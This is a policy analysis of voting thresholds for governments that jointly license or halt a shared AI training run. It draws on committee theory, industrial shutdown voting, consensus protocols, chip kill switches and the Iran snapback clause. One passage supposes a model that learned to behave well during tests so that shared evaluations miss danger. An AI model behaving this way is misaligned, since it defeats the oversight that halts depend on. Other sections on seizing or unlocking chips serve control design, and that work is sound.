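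They also compare committees with two other kinds of organisation. In a hierarchy, a project must be approved at each level in turn, so any level can reject it. In a polyarchy, any one unit can accept it. Requiring every custodian's signature for a run follows the hierarchy's rule, while letting any single custodian license it follows the polyarchy's. A hierarchy saves effort because the review ends at the first rejection. Reviewing a run in turn would save custodians almost no effort, since a safe run would go through 4.9 reviews on average instead of five, and they would wait longer for the answer.

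Sah and Stiglitz combine the odds and the losses in one number, which in the notation above is o × M/F. They show that the best k rises with this number. With the error rates in the example, requiring all n signatures is best when

o × M/F ≥ 3.3ⁿ⁻¹/70

Here 3.3 (0.99/0.3) is the factor by which one custodian's silence raises the odds of safety, and 70 is the factor by which one alarm raises the odds of danger. For five custodians, the right-hand side is still 1.694.

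If the odds of danger are 1 to 1,000, a missed halt would have to be about 201,000 times as bad as a false one to justify giving each of nine custodians their own off-switch, which is one reading of MacAskill's plan. Between about 870 and 201,000 times, requiring two refusals is best. Two refusals are easier to get in a larger group, so with nine custodians a two-refusal rule misses only 0.04 per cent of dangers, while a one-refusal rule would halt 8.6 per cent of safe runs. Sah and Stiglitz find the same general pattern: as a committee grows, the best number of approvals to require rises, but by less than the number of members added. The number of refusals needed to block should therefore rise too, and a project should reconsider it each time it admits new custodians.

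The case for majority rule is strongest when the two errors are equally bad and equally likely. *A Note on the Possible Advantage of Size Flexibility in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 2017) states that a simple majority then always does better than unanimity, provided the group's size is fixed and its members are equally competent. With five members who are each right 70 per cent of the time, the paper's formula gives unanimity a 58 per cent chance of the correct decision, against 84 per cent for a majority. A shared training run may be far from that symmetrical case. *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the best rule for a more general choice between two options.

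If custodians differ in skill, their votes should count differently. Suppose one custodian raised false alarms a tenth as often as the others but was equally good at spotting danger. If it raised an alarm while the other four stayed silent, the odds of danger would still rise by a factor of 5.9, enough to justify a halt at a ratio of 169. Governments would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that ranked them by competence, but they might let an expert body trigger a halt on its own, even if no single government could.

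### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives a similar warning about groups of well-meaning people in which any one member can take an action that affects everyone. Each person estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person therefore decides the outcome, and the group acts too often even if nobody is biased or selfish. With five people and typical errors of size 1, an action whose true value is −1 goes ahead about 58 per cent of the time.

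The same thing happens in reverse when any member can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues call the two cases "formally equivalent" and give the example of a treaty that takes effect only once every signatory ratifies it. If any of five custodians can stop a training run, the most pessimistic one decides whether it continues. A run with a true value of +1 would stop 58 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent if two custodians had to agree to stop it and 3 per cent if three did.

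Bostrom and colleagues' first remedy is to share evidence, which may settle the disagreement. If that fails, each person can ask what the action would be worth if their own estimate turned out to be the most extreme in the group. A custodian would ask whether the run would still look dangerous if the other four had all judged it safe. In one version of their model, the best policy for four people is to act only on an estimate of at least 1, instead of anything above zero. A custodian with a veto would likewise stop the run only if it estimated the run's value at below −1. Members can also agree to obey a group decision they think is mistaken, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

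Bostrom and his co-authors' model of the unilateralist's curse measures gains and losses on the same scale and treats large overestimates and underestimates as equally likely. It therefore doesn't capture the main reason for making halts easy, which is that a missed danger might do thousands of times more harm than a needless stop. They also note that the curse is milder when people can undo the action. A halted run can be restarted, but a released or stolen model may be impossible to recover. Even as a warning against acting alone, the curse has limited historical support. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes their concession that past experience doesn't clearly favour their principle of conformity.

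### Voting in industrial safety systems

Engineers make the same choice when they design automatic shutdowns for chemical plants and oil platforms. A sensor may fail to trip the shutdown when it should, or trip it for no reason. With several sensors, engineers decide how many must signal a shutdown before the plant stops. Under one-out-of-two voting, either of two sensors can stop the plant. Two-out-of-two voting requires both, and two-out-of-three voting requires any two of three.

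In an illustration from the safety consultancy Kenexis, Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), a single device fails to act on 3.3 per cent of the occasions when it is needed. Adding a second device and letting either stop the plant cuts this to 0.14 per cent but doubles the rate of needless trips. If both must agree, as Instrumentation Tools' *2oo2 Voting Architecture* explains, needless trips become far rarer, but the system is twice as likely as a single device to fail when needed. Instrumentation Tools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture* gives the ratios for three devices, from which the last row follows:

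| Voting rule | Fails to act when needed | Needless trips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single device | 3.3% | Baseline |
| One out of two | 0.14% | Twice the baseline |
| Two out of two | 6.6% | Far below the baseline |
| Two out of three | 0.42% | Three times the two-out-of-two rate |

The factor of three comes from the three pairs that three devices can form. Two-out-of-three voting fails to act if any two devices fail to respond, and it trips needlessly if any two give a false signal. It still does much better than a single device on both counts, and engineers often choose it despite the extra cost. Like the two-refusal rule for five custodians, it falls between the extremes.

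Besides interrupting production, needless trips stress equipment and create hazards when operators restore the system, according to Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, writes that the standard IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a rate of needless trips, but that safety engineers often concentrate on failures to act and are unfamiliar with this rate. Designers of an AI off-switch could easily make the same mistake. A treaty that set maximum rates for both false halts and missed ones would force them to estimate both.

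### Custodians who read the same report

Adding voters helps much less if they all make the same mistake. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) sets out another safety standard's formulas, which include a separate term for faults that disable several devices together. That term is identical for one-out-of-two and two-out-of-three voting, so switching between them does not reduce it. Kenexis' figure of 0.14 per cent is about what independent failures would produce, but it would rise to about 0.45 per cent if one fault in ten hit both devices at once.

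Custodians are more likely than pressure sensors to fail together. All five governments might rely on one set of safety tests by the project's own engineers, and if a model had learned to behave well during tests, all five would wrongly judge it safe. Suppose that in one review out of five they all adopt the verdict of a shared report, which has the same error rates as a custodian, and that they judge independently in the other reviews.

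| Refusals needed to halt (h) | False halt, if the run is safe | Missed halt, if it is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.28% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 0.20% | 19.0% |

The one-refusal rule now misses 6.2 per cent of dangers instead of 0.24 per cent. Nearly all of these misses come from the shared report, and no threshold can help when nobody raises an alarm. The break-even ratios of 7 and 1,694 don't change in this model, because the shared report adds the same amount to every row. But the choice of h matters less, and it wouldn't matter at all if the custodians always relied on the same report. Paying for a second, independent set of tests could then prevent more missed halts than any change to the voting rule.

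Letting one custodian halt training alone is most useful when the custodians monitor different things. One might run its own tests on the model while another monitors the data centres for theft. Each would then have evidence that the others lacked, so if one wanted to halt training, the others' silence would be a weaker reason to doubt its judgment.

### Signing in spite of a warning

Custodians who know the voting rule might not vote according to their own evidence. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that requiring a unanimous jury to convict can lead jurors to convict defendants they privately think innocent. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who assumes they will may conclude that they must have good evidence, and vote with them.

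Continuing a training run corresponds to convicting in a jury trial. Suppose all five custodians must sign for training to continue, the run is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and wrongly continuing is as bad as wrongly halting. Each custodian has a private test that is right 70 per cent of the time. A custodian whose test indicates danger reasons that its refusal matters only if the other four are ready to sign, and that four good results would outweigh its bad one. But if everyone signed for this reason, the signatures would carry no information. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) gives a formula for the balance between these two effects, which implies that a custodian with a bad result in this example signs anyway about 58 per cent of the time.

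A dangerous run continues 17.8 per cent of the time, and a safe run stops 49 per cent of the time. Under majority rule, where three refusals stop a run, both figures would be lower, at 16.3 and 16 per cent, if everyone followed their own test. If the custodians had followed their tests under the unanimous rule, a dangerous run would have continued only 0.24 per cent of the time.

This problem disappears when the stakes are high enough. A custodian that considers a halt worthwhile even after four good results has no reason to sign against its own evidence. One-refusal halting is the best rule under the same condition, so strategic signing is mainly a danger when designers grant a veto that the stakes don't justify. It can still arise if custodians disagree about the stakes. A custodian that thinks a missed halt is only moderately bad might sign despite an alarm that its partners would have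 wanted it to act on.

Talking before the vote can also help. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication and mistrials to the jury model and identifies conditions in which jurors vote sincerely and unanimity does better than any other rule. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports that people do vote strategically in experiments, but generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted.

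Bouton and colleagues tested a rule that lets voters express doubt without blocking the decision. Each could consent, dissent or veto, and the proposal passed if a majority consented and nobody vetoed. Everyone in a group earned the same reward for a correct decision. When good and bad signals were equally informative, these groups made about a third as many mistakes as groups under plain unanimity. When the bad signal was much stronger, the two rules performed about equally well, and both did far better than simple majority.

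Five custodians could use the same arrangement. Renewal would need at least three signatures and no veto, and a custodian with mild doubts could withhold its signature without stopping the run. The options would need careful labels, because results changed significantly when Bouton and colleagues kept the rule the same but described the choices differently, with abstention as one of them. Custodians might use an option marked "veto" less readily than one marked "request a halt", even if both stopped the chips.

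### Reluctance to act alone

A custodian that stops the run alone takes all the blame if it was wrong, whereas one that stays silent shares the blame with everyone else. Even if stopping was right, the custodian may never be able to prove it, because the disaster didn't happen. A government that depends on its partners for trade or defence might therefore see the danger and sign anyway. The experiments by Bouton and colleagues don't measure this fear of blame, since no voter faced a separate penalty for a mistaken veto.

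If custodians who spot a danger are willing to refuse only half the time, each one's chance of acting on a real danger falls from 70 to 35 per cent, and a one-refusal rule misses 11.6 per cent of dangers instead of 0.24 per cent. If they are willing only one time in five, it misses 47 per cent. A three-refusal rule whose custodians are never reluctant misses 16.3 per cent, and the one-refusal rule does worse than that once fewer than about 43 per cent of alarmed custodians are willing to act.

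Requiring three refusals to halt training might make each custodian more willing to refuse, because no single government would be responsible for the halt. But each would also have to believe that two others would join it, and the first to object would still be exposed. Under a one-refusal rule, a custodian willing to refuse can at least be sure of halting training.

Under an expiring licence, a nervous government can halt training without saying so, by missing the renewal deadline and blaming a server fault. Its partners can't easily tell whether the fault is real. This makes halting easier than under a system of stop orders, where a government has to issue an explicit order in its own name and may be reluctant to do so. But the other custodians don't learn that one of them has seen something alarming, and they may help to repair the supposed fault.

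### When stopping is dangerous too

The strongest reason to fear false halts is that a rival outside the project may keep training. If the shared run is careful and the rival is reckless, a needless halt could do far more harm than leaving chips idle, because the rival could build a comparable system first and cause the disaster that the halt was supposed to prevent.

The size of this effect limits M/F. Suppose a false halt raises the chance of an equally bad disaster elsewhere by x. A false halt is then at least x times as bad as a missed one, so M/F can't exceed 1/x. At odds of 1 to 1,000, M/F must reach 1,694 to justify letting one custodian stop the run, and two refusals become better than three at 7. If x is 1 per cent, M/F is at most 100, which is far below the first threshold but well above the second. Letting one custodian stop the run is best only if x is below about 0.06 per cent,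 and a majority rule is best only if x is above about 14 per cent.

Rivals also make a justified halt less useful. If a rival would go on to cause the same disaster half the time, stopping the shared run saves only half as much, and all the break-even ratios double. Under a one-refusal rule, a hostile government could also cause a halt by bribing just one of the five custodians or by feeding false evidence to whichever was easiest to fool.

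Supporters of an easy halt can reply that x depends on how long the stop lasts. A rival several months behind would gain little from a two-day halt of the shared run, so a false halt that the custodians quickly corrected would rarely change who finished first. A false halt is more worrying if it lasts long or the race is close. The odds of danger also matter. If evidence during training raised them from 1:1,000 to 1:100, letting a single refusal halt the run would be best for x up to about 0.6 per cent, ten times the earlier limit. Both the project's lead and the apparent danger can change from month to month, but the custodians would probably have to agree on h before training began.

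## Does the rule resist a seizing host as well as a symmetric one does?

Compared with a symmetric rule, an asymmetric quorum makes it harder for a government that seizes the data centre on its soil to run the system alone. However, the government can more easily shut the run down for everyone, which it may want to do because it fears the model or wants something to bargain with. It can also more easily stop its partners from carrying on without it.

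### Counting the keys

Suppose the locks on the chips hold, so nothing runs without a licence. A licence takes c signatures out of n. The seizing host controls s keys, counting its own and any it has stolen or extorted. Then:

- the host can run the system alone if s ≥ c;
- it can stop everyone if s ≥ n − c + 1;
- the others can go on without it if n − s ≥ c.

The host can stop everyone in exactly the cases where the others can't go on without it. Shutting the run down and holding the partners back therefore take the same number of keys, at least while the host's own chips still need a licence. With five custodians, the results are:

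| Keys the host controls | 3 of 5 must renew | 4 of 5 must renew | 5 of 5 must renew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Others can go on without it | Others can go on without it | Host can stop everyone |
| 2 | Others can go on without it | Host can stop everyone | Host can stop everyone |
| 3 | Host can run alone, others can't | Host can stop everyone but can't run alone | Host can stop everyone but can't run alone |

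To continue without the host, the partners must be able to license their own chips but not the seized ones. Petrie's design allows this because each licence is tied to a random number generated by one particular circuit. Aarne and Petrie also describe licences for individual devices, which governments could withhold from chips that had supposedly gone missing.

A rule that requires c of n signatures for renewal withstands a takeover by a host with up to c − 1 keys and a shutdown by a host with up to n − c. The two numbers add up to n − 1, so requiring one more signature lets the rule withstand one more stolen key in a takeover and one fewer in a shutdown. A 3-of-5 rule withstands two stolen keys in either case. A 4-of-5 rule withstands three in a takeover and one in a shutdown, and a 5-of-5 rule withstands four in a takeover and none in a shutdown.

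To withstand both a takeover and a shutdown by a host with s keys, c must be at least s + 1 and at most n − s. Such a number exists only if

n ≥ 2s + 1

Five custodians can therefore protect themselves on both counts against a host with two keys only if c = 3. Against a host with one key, c can be 2, 3 or 4. If any one custodian can halt the run by refusing, c equals n, so a host with even one key can halt it too. Adding custodians doesn't help if all of them still have to sign.

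A shutdown may be the less serious of the two outcomes, since an asymmetric rule is meant to make stopping easy. But the chips respond the same way whether a custodian refuses because it has seen something alarming or a host refuses in order to extract concessions.

The power to stop everyone can also deter a host from seizing the machines. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing power, a state that was falling behind could press the leader to slow down or share its technology. They don't expect states to use this power regularly, because the threat alone would give them enough leverage. When all five must renew, any one partner can threaten a seizing host this way, so the host would have to win over all four. Under a 3-of-5 rule, it would need to win over only two.

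The same inequalities apply to weighted votes, with s as the host's share of the total. No threshold can withstand both a takeover and a shutdown by a member with half the votes or more. The Forethought plan gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes, so it would be such a member if the custodians used those voting shares to renew licences. The plan's rule for decrypting the weights counts each founder equally and requires six of nine, so it withstands a takeover by a host with up to five keys and a shutdown by a host with up to three.

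### The same limits in distributed computing

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem when they began keeping copies of a file on several machines. Gifford (1979), in *Weighted Voting for Replicated Data*, gave each copy some number of votes. The votes needed to read the file and the votes needed to change it must add up to more than the total number of votes. Every read therefore includes at least one copy that received the last change, so the reader always finds the latest version.

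Similarly, because c + h = n + 1, any group large enough to renew the licence shares a member with any group large enough to halt the run. That member can't both sign and refuse, so only one of the groups can succeed.

In one of Gifford's examples, three servers each hold a copy of the same data and are each unavailable 1 per cent of the time. Users can read from any one server, but a change has to reach all three. Reading fails about once in a million attempts, while writing fails 3 per cent of the time. Similarly, if a training run needs every custodian's signature to continue, a halt is very hard to prevent because renewal is so easy to block.

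Research on blockchains, which keep shared records on many machines, separates two kinds of failure. Safety fails if two users see contradictory records, and liveness fails if a valid transaction never goes through. *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum* (Neu, Sridhar and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known limit for networks that may delay messages for an unknown time. If a system stays safe with a share S of dishonest machines and stays live with a share L, then 2L + S cannot exceed 1. Classic systems set both shares at one third. If every machine has to confirm each transaction, S rises to 1 and L falls to 0, as under unanimous renewal. If four fifths must confirm, S is three fifths and L is one fifth.

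The blockchain limit is stricter than the one for licences because a dishonest machine can confirm two contradictory records. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a host with one key could similarly join two other custodians in licensing one set of work and secretly join the remaining two in licensing another. Each pair would think its licence was the only one. Under a 4-of-5 rule, any two groups of four share at least three members, so at least three custodians would have to sign both licences.

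Any two groups of c custodians share at least 2c − n members. To rule out contradictory licences, this overlap must be larger than s, so that at least one shared member is honest. If the run must also survive a refusal by the host, n must be at least 3s + 1. With five custodians and a host that controls one key, c = 4 is the only threshold that prevents a takeover, a shutdown and contradictory licences.

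Neu and colleagues also give a reason to protect safety more heavily than liveness when the stakes are high. Operators can restore liveness by removing the dishonest machines, but a contradiction does its harm as soon as it appears. Partners in a shared run could likewise restart after removing the host, but they couldn't take back a model the host had finished and copied. This favours a higher c, provided the partners can remove the host.

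The host's aims matter too. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019) describes "alive-but-corrupt" machines, which attack safety but don't try to stop the system. A host that wants the model for itself resembles such a machine. If designers knew that every host would want only that, they could require all five signatures without fearing a hostile shutdown. But a host that fails to collect enough keys to run the system can still use its own key to stop everyone, if only to force its partners to negotiate.

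Timing also affects how much protection a rule gives. *Multi-Threshold Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Momose and Ren, 2021) presents a system that stays safe with up to two thirds of its machines dishonest if messages arrive within a known time, but with only up to one third if messages can be late. In both cases, it stays live with up to one third dishonest. A seizing host can delay messages for as long as it likes, so its partners shouldn't rely on a stop signal or any other protection against it that needs messages to arrive on time.

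### When the host ignores the stop signal

Five custodians could operate under either of two rules. The first requires all five to renew the licence. The second requires only three to renew it, but lets any one custodian send a stop signal. In peacetime, one custodian can halt the run under either rule, though sending a stop signal works faster than refusing to renew.

Suppose a host seizes its machines and controls three of the five keys. If renewal requires all five, the host still needs two more signatures, and its chips stop when the current licence expires. If renewal requires only three, the host can sign its own licences and disconnect the cable that would carry the stop signal, so the chips keep training even if its two remaining partners order a halt.

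Gifford's condition explains the difference. It requires the two quorums to add up to more than the total number of custodians, but the stop order takes one custodian and the licence takes three, out of five. A valid licence and a valid stop order can therefore exist at the same time. The chips act on whichever reaches them, and the host controls what reaches them.

The host can also send the stop signal to its partners' chips. The partners could breach the agreement by disconnecting their own cables, and carry on if they had three keys between them. For anyone willing to do this, the rule would work as an ordinary 3-of-5 rule. But if the host sent the signal before its partners reacted, their chips would stop until they met the resume threshold. That threshold must be five out of five for a lone custodian's halt to hold, so the partners could not restart without the host's signature.

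A host with three keys could therefore run its own machines and keep everyone else's switched off. The combined rule resists a takeover no better than a 3-of-5 licence does, and it resists a shutdown no better than a 5-of-5 licence does. The custodians can avoid this combination of weaknesses by requiring all five signatures for the licence and using the signal only to speed up a halt. The signal then gives a seizing host no new power, because the host could already stop everyone by refusing to sign.

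### Coerced and silenced key-holders

The number of keys a host controls can change after the custodians sign the agreement. A host might threaten a smaller partner's trade, bribe an official or arrest one who was visiting. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of getting each of the other four keys, independently of the rest:

| Signatures needed to renew | Chance that the host can run alone | Chance that it can stop everyone |
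| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 59% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 100% |

Raising the requirement from three signatures to four lowers the takeover risk by 15.4 percentage points and raises the shutdown risk by 41 points. This is worthwhile if a takeover would be more than about 2.7 times as bad as a shutdown. Going from four to five is worthwhile if a takeover would be more than 16 times as bad. The case for requiring more signatures is stronger when the keys are easier to steal. If the host had an even chance of getting each key, requiring all five would be the best choice once a takeover was more than half as bad as a shutdown.

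The calculation treats a signature as no harder to obtain than a refusal, but a refusal should be easier to arrange. To run the system, the host needs a partner's key or an official who will sign. To stop it, the host only has to keep the partner's signature from arriving, perhaps by cutting a cable or attacking a server. If the host can sign with a keys and silence b keys, counting those it controls in both numbers, c must be greater than a and no greater than n − b. Withstanding both a takeover and a shutdown then requires

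n ≥ a + b + 1

If a host held only its own key and cut off two partners, then a = 1 and b = 3. This would stop the run even under a symmetric 3-of-5 rule, and only c = 2 would withstand it. Asymmetry makes this attack easier, because under a 4-of-5 rule the host needs to cut off only one partner. The stoppage may be temporary. Petrie suggests satellite links as a backup for delivering licences, and a partner that had been cut off could use one to send its signature.

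One owner can also control five separate keys from the start. Neu and colleagues report that in June 2023 a single organisation, Lido, controlled more than a third of the machines that confirm transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, which was above the share of faulty machines the system was designed to withstand. If three custodians bought their key-storage equipment from the same company, the government of that company's country might be able to obtain all three keys at once. A 4-of-5 rule would then still prevent a takeover unless the host got a fourth key elsewhere, but a 3-of-5 rule would not.

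### When the chips stop checking signatures

A host with enough time may be able to remove the locks. Petrie describes editing a chip's circuits with a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire very small connections, and disrupting the chip's checks with lasers or sudden changes in voltage. Both attacks would be slow on his design. The parts of a modern AI chip are smaller than the most common ion-beam tools can resolve, and the host would need to make thousands of precise edits per chip. Nobody knows how fast a host could work, but unlocking 10,000 chips would take 100 days at 100 chips a day and almost three years at ten a day.

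The number of signatures the treaty requires doesn't constrain a host that has unlocked its chips or can forge signatures, for example because it has secretly found a weakness in the cryptography. But it still constrains the partners. Suppose the host has unlocked its own machines and holds only one key. Under a 3-of-5 or 4-of-5 rule, the partners can license their machines and keep pace. A 5-of-5 rule is the best against a host that needs licences, but it is the worst here, because the host can run its own machines and switch off everyone else's by refusing to sign.

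A host might develop its method in secret and seize the machines only when it was ready. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state in this position could also block changes to the rules, and that other states that feared this advantage might take drastic action or reject the agreement.

They also offer a simple model of when breaking an agreement pays. Let the value of keeping the agreement be 1, and the value of winning an AI race U. If the first to break it wins the race with probability p, and the race ends in catastrophe with probability d, breaking the agreement is unattractive when

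U × (1 − d) × p < 1

Losing and catastrophe both count as zero. With U = 1.5 and d = 10 per cent, the agreement is stable if p is below 74 per cent. A rule that lets one host disable its partners' chips would raise p. If it raised p from 60 to 90 per cent, the left-hand side would rise from 0.81 to about 1.22, and a seizure would become attractive.

If d, the chance of catastrophe, is high enough, a seizure isn't worthwhile even when the host is sure to win. Aarne and Petrie give the cut-off as 1/U, but their formula implies 1 − 1/U. With U = 1.5, a one-in-three chance of catastrophe is therefore enough to remove the incentive to seize. The model has only two sides and assumes that both value the outcomes the same way, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

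Chips outside the licence scheme cause much the same problem. A country may have kept older chips or started making new ones without locks. Aarne and Petrie think new production would grow gradually enough for other states to react, because no state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and governments could deliberately keep it that way. A country that already had a stockpile of older chips would give other states less warning.

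In the run that is 80 days into a 100-day schedule, half the machines are in the host country and every site has a complete copy of the model. The host seizes its half but can't unlock it. It also has a stock of older chips with a tenth of the project's total computing power, which would need 200 days to finish the training. Under a 3-of-5 or 4-of-5 rule, the partners can license their own half and finish in 40 days. Under a 5-of-5 rule, their half stays idle until they replace the keys, which they would have to do within 160 days to finish before the host.

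If a host's chips have the weights in readable form, it can leave with a complete checkpoint and copy it without anyone's signature. Asymmetry can still help before the host leaves. If one partner notices preparations for a seizure and can halt the run alone on day 40, the host gets a model with 60 per cent of its training still to do, instead of one with 20 per cent left on day 80. After the host has left, asymmetry hurts if the partners' best response is to continue, because they need enough signatures without the host's. If the stolen model is finished, the threshold makes no difference, since the host can run it on a few chips that never check for a licence.

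### Expelling the host

Even partners that can continue the run without the host will want to replace the keys. Without the host, a 4-of-5 rule becomes 4-of-4, so any one partner can stop the run by accident or on purpose. A new 3-of-4 rule would remove that problem, but someone has to approve it.

Gifford faced the same question when he allowed the owners of a file to change its voting rules. He required each change to reach enough copies to satisfy both the old rule and the new one. Otherwise some machines could keep using the old rule because they had not received the change. Moving from 4 of 5 to 3 of 4 meets this condition if the four partners agree. Moving from 5 of 5 to anything else requires the host's signature, so a unanimity rule lets the host block its own expulsion.

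This is hard to avoid because, as explained earlier, changing the voting rule must require at least as many signatures as a renewal, which takes c. But the partners can expel a host with s keys only if the change requires no more than n − s signatures. Both conditions can hold only if c ≤ n − s, which is also the condition for renewing without the host. So if the partners can't renew without the host's keys, they can't expel it by the ordinary procedure either.

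The treaty could make an exception and let the other four custodians expel the fifth for seizing the machines it hosts. But the chips could not check the accusation, so four custodians that wanted to continue a dangerous run could use the same procedure to expel one that had refused to renew the licence. Each custodian's veto would then last only as long as an expulsion took. If the procedure took two months, a lone objector could halt the run for two months, and the partners of a seizing host would be unable to run their machines for the same period.

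New keys also have to be installed on the chips. Petrie's design doesn't allow this because its public keys are permanent, but chips with updatable firmware can accept new ones. A seizing host won't install an update that locks it out, so its chips will keep accepting the old keys, which remain worth stealing for as long as the chips work.

The partners can deal with this by destroying their old keys. Petrie treats the loss of signing keys as a danger, but here it would protect the partners. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a theft affects only one batch. If each country's chips formed a batch, the partners could destroy the keys for the seized batch and keep using the keys for their own chips.

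Asymmetry helps against a host that seizes the chips. Once fewer than c keys survive, the chips are useless unless the host breaks their locks. If all five signatures are required, one partner can make the chips useless by destroying its own key and every backup. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three partners have to destroy their keys and backups before the host gets them.

A partner that destroyed its keys could never undo that, even if the host withdrew its soldiers a week later. The partners might therefore prefer to let the existing licence run out, which would also stop the chips. Waiting is safe as long as the host can't get c keys, and c = 5 gives them the most time.

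### Machines that owners can disable from afar

The best-known plan to disable expensive machines after an invasion is for chip factories. In May 2024, Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready* reported that the Dutch company ASML could remotely shut down its most advanced chipmaking machines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Unnamed sources said ASML had assured Dutch officials of this when the officials asked what would happen if China invaded Taiwan. The Dutch government had also simulated an invasion. ASML and TSMC declined to comment, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a shutdown.

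According to the same sources, ASML's machines need such frequent upkeep that they soon stop working without the company's spare parts. An invader might be able to block the remote shutdown by disconnecting the machines, but it would still run out of parts. The supply of parts works like a licence that ASML has to keep renewing. Some customers do part of the routine maintenance themselves, so an invader that kept the local engineers could keep the machines running a little longer.

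TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had told CNN the previous September that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave its factory inoperable. The arrangement has one supplier, one off-switch and no vote. It also has a simpler purpose than the custodians' rule. ASML and the Dutch government want to make sure an invader can't use the machines, but they don't need to keep the factory running without the invader, so a very low halt threshold suits them.

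An invader can't copy a chip factory over the internet, so switching off the machines achieves most of what the defenders want. Switching off a seized data centre would prevent further training there but would not recover any weights the host had already copied. The arrangement is therefore better evidence that governments will consider remote shutdown as a defence than that shutdown would protect a shared AI model.

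Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, says that its chips have no comparable switch. Its August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, says they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no 'kill switches and backdoors'* reports that the Chinese internet regulator had summoned the company over the H20, a chip it sells in China. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown, which Nvidia denied.

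Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* describes a proposed American law, the Chip Security Act, that would require exported AI chips to verify their location. It also reports that the White House was considering chip tracking to prevent smuggling. Neither measure would let several governments stop a chip together.

Nvidia's main objection is that a switch built into the hardware gives hackers a single point to attack. Its security chief compares a chip with such a switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The company also has a commercial interest in the argument. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia's sales forecast would have been about $8 billion higher if the United States had not halted H20 exports.

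The objection has some force against a rule that requires all five signatures. A hacker would have to steal all five keys to run the chips without permission, but could stop them by destroying or blocking just one. Under a 3-of-5 or 4-of-5 rule, compromising a single key would not be enough to do either.

Sharma, in *'Kill switch'*, finds no widely documented case in which a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Intel has acknowledged remotely disabling commercial chips over an export violation. He warns that the next generation of chips may include a switch for this, and notes that buyers can influence it through their purchase agreements. The custodians of a shared run would be unusual buyers, because they would have to insist on a switch that their own partners could use against them.

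## What has happened under real rules that let one member stop the rest?

Governments have agreed to rules that let a single member stop something the rest want to continue, though they have never shared an off-switch for AI chips. One rule lets a single member restore United Nations sanctions on Iran. Another lets any member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) block the appointment of its appeal judges, and a third ends the European Union's sanctions on Russia unless every member state renews them.

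### The clause that brings sanctions back

In 2015 Iran agreed with six countries and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously in Resolution 2231. The Council has 15 members, and a resolution needs nine votes in favour and no veto from the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. If Iran broke the deal, Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to restore the sanctions.

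The negotiators avoided this by reversing the question put to the vote. Under the text in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), the procedure, known as snapback, works as follows:

1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is another participant's "significant non-performance".
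2. If no Council member submits a draft resolution to continue the relief within ten days, the Council's president must submit one.
3. The Council votes on the draft within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the Council doesn't adopt it, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day.

The sanctions relief continued by default until a state complained. After a complaint, it expired in 30 days unless the Council renewed it, which took nine votes and no veto. France could both complain and veto the renewal, so the halt threshold h was 1. Germany could also complain, but it had no veto, so it needed either a permanent member to veto the renewal or at least seven members (15 − 9 + 1) to withhold their votes. If the state that complained told the Council within the 30 days that the problem was resolved, the relief continued.

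### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions anyway on 20 August 2020 (Davenport, *Nations Rebuff U.S. on Iran*, 2020). Britain, France and Germany, still in the deal, immediately rejected the attempt (DW, *UN rejects US push to 'snapback' Iran sanctions*, 2020).

The dispute was about whether the United States still counted as a participant after leaving the deal. Its lawyers argued, in a letter in the records of the United Nations (2020), that the resolution gave it a fixed right to start the process. The resolution lists the United States by name among the participants, and in their view leaving a non-binding political deal could not change a Council resolution. The other side argued that a country that had left the deal could not use a right reserved for its participants.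 The resolution has no rule on what happens to that right when a participant leaves.

Thirteen of the 15 Security Council members wrote to the Council's president to oppose the American claim, according to the *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. Only the United States and the Dominican Republic did not. On 25 August the president, Indonesia's ambassador, said he could take no further action because the members disagreed. Niger took over the presidency in September and stood by that decision, according to The Jakarta Post's *New UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move* (2020).

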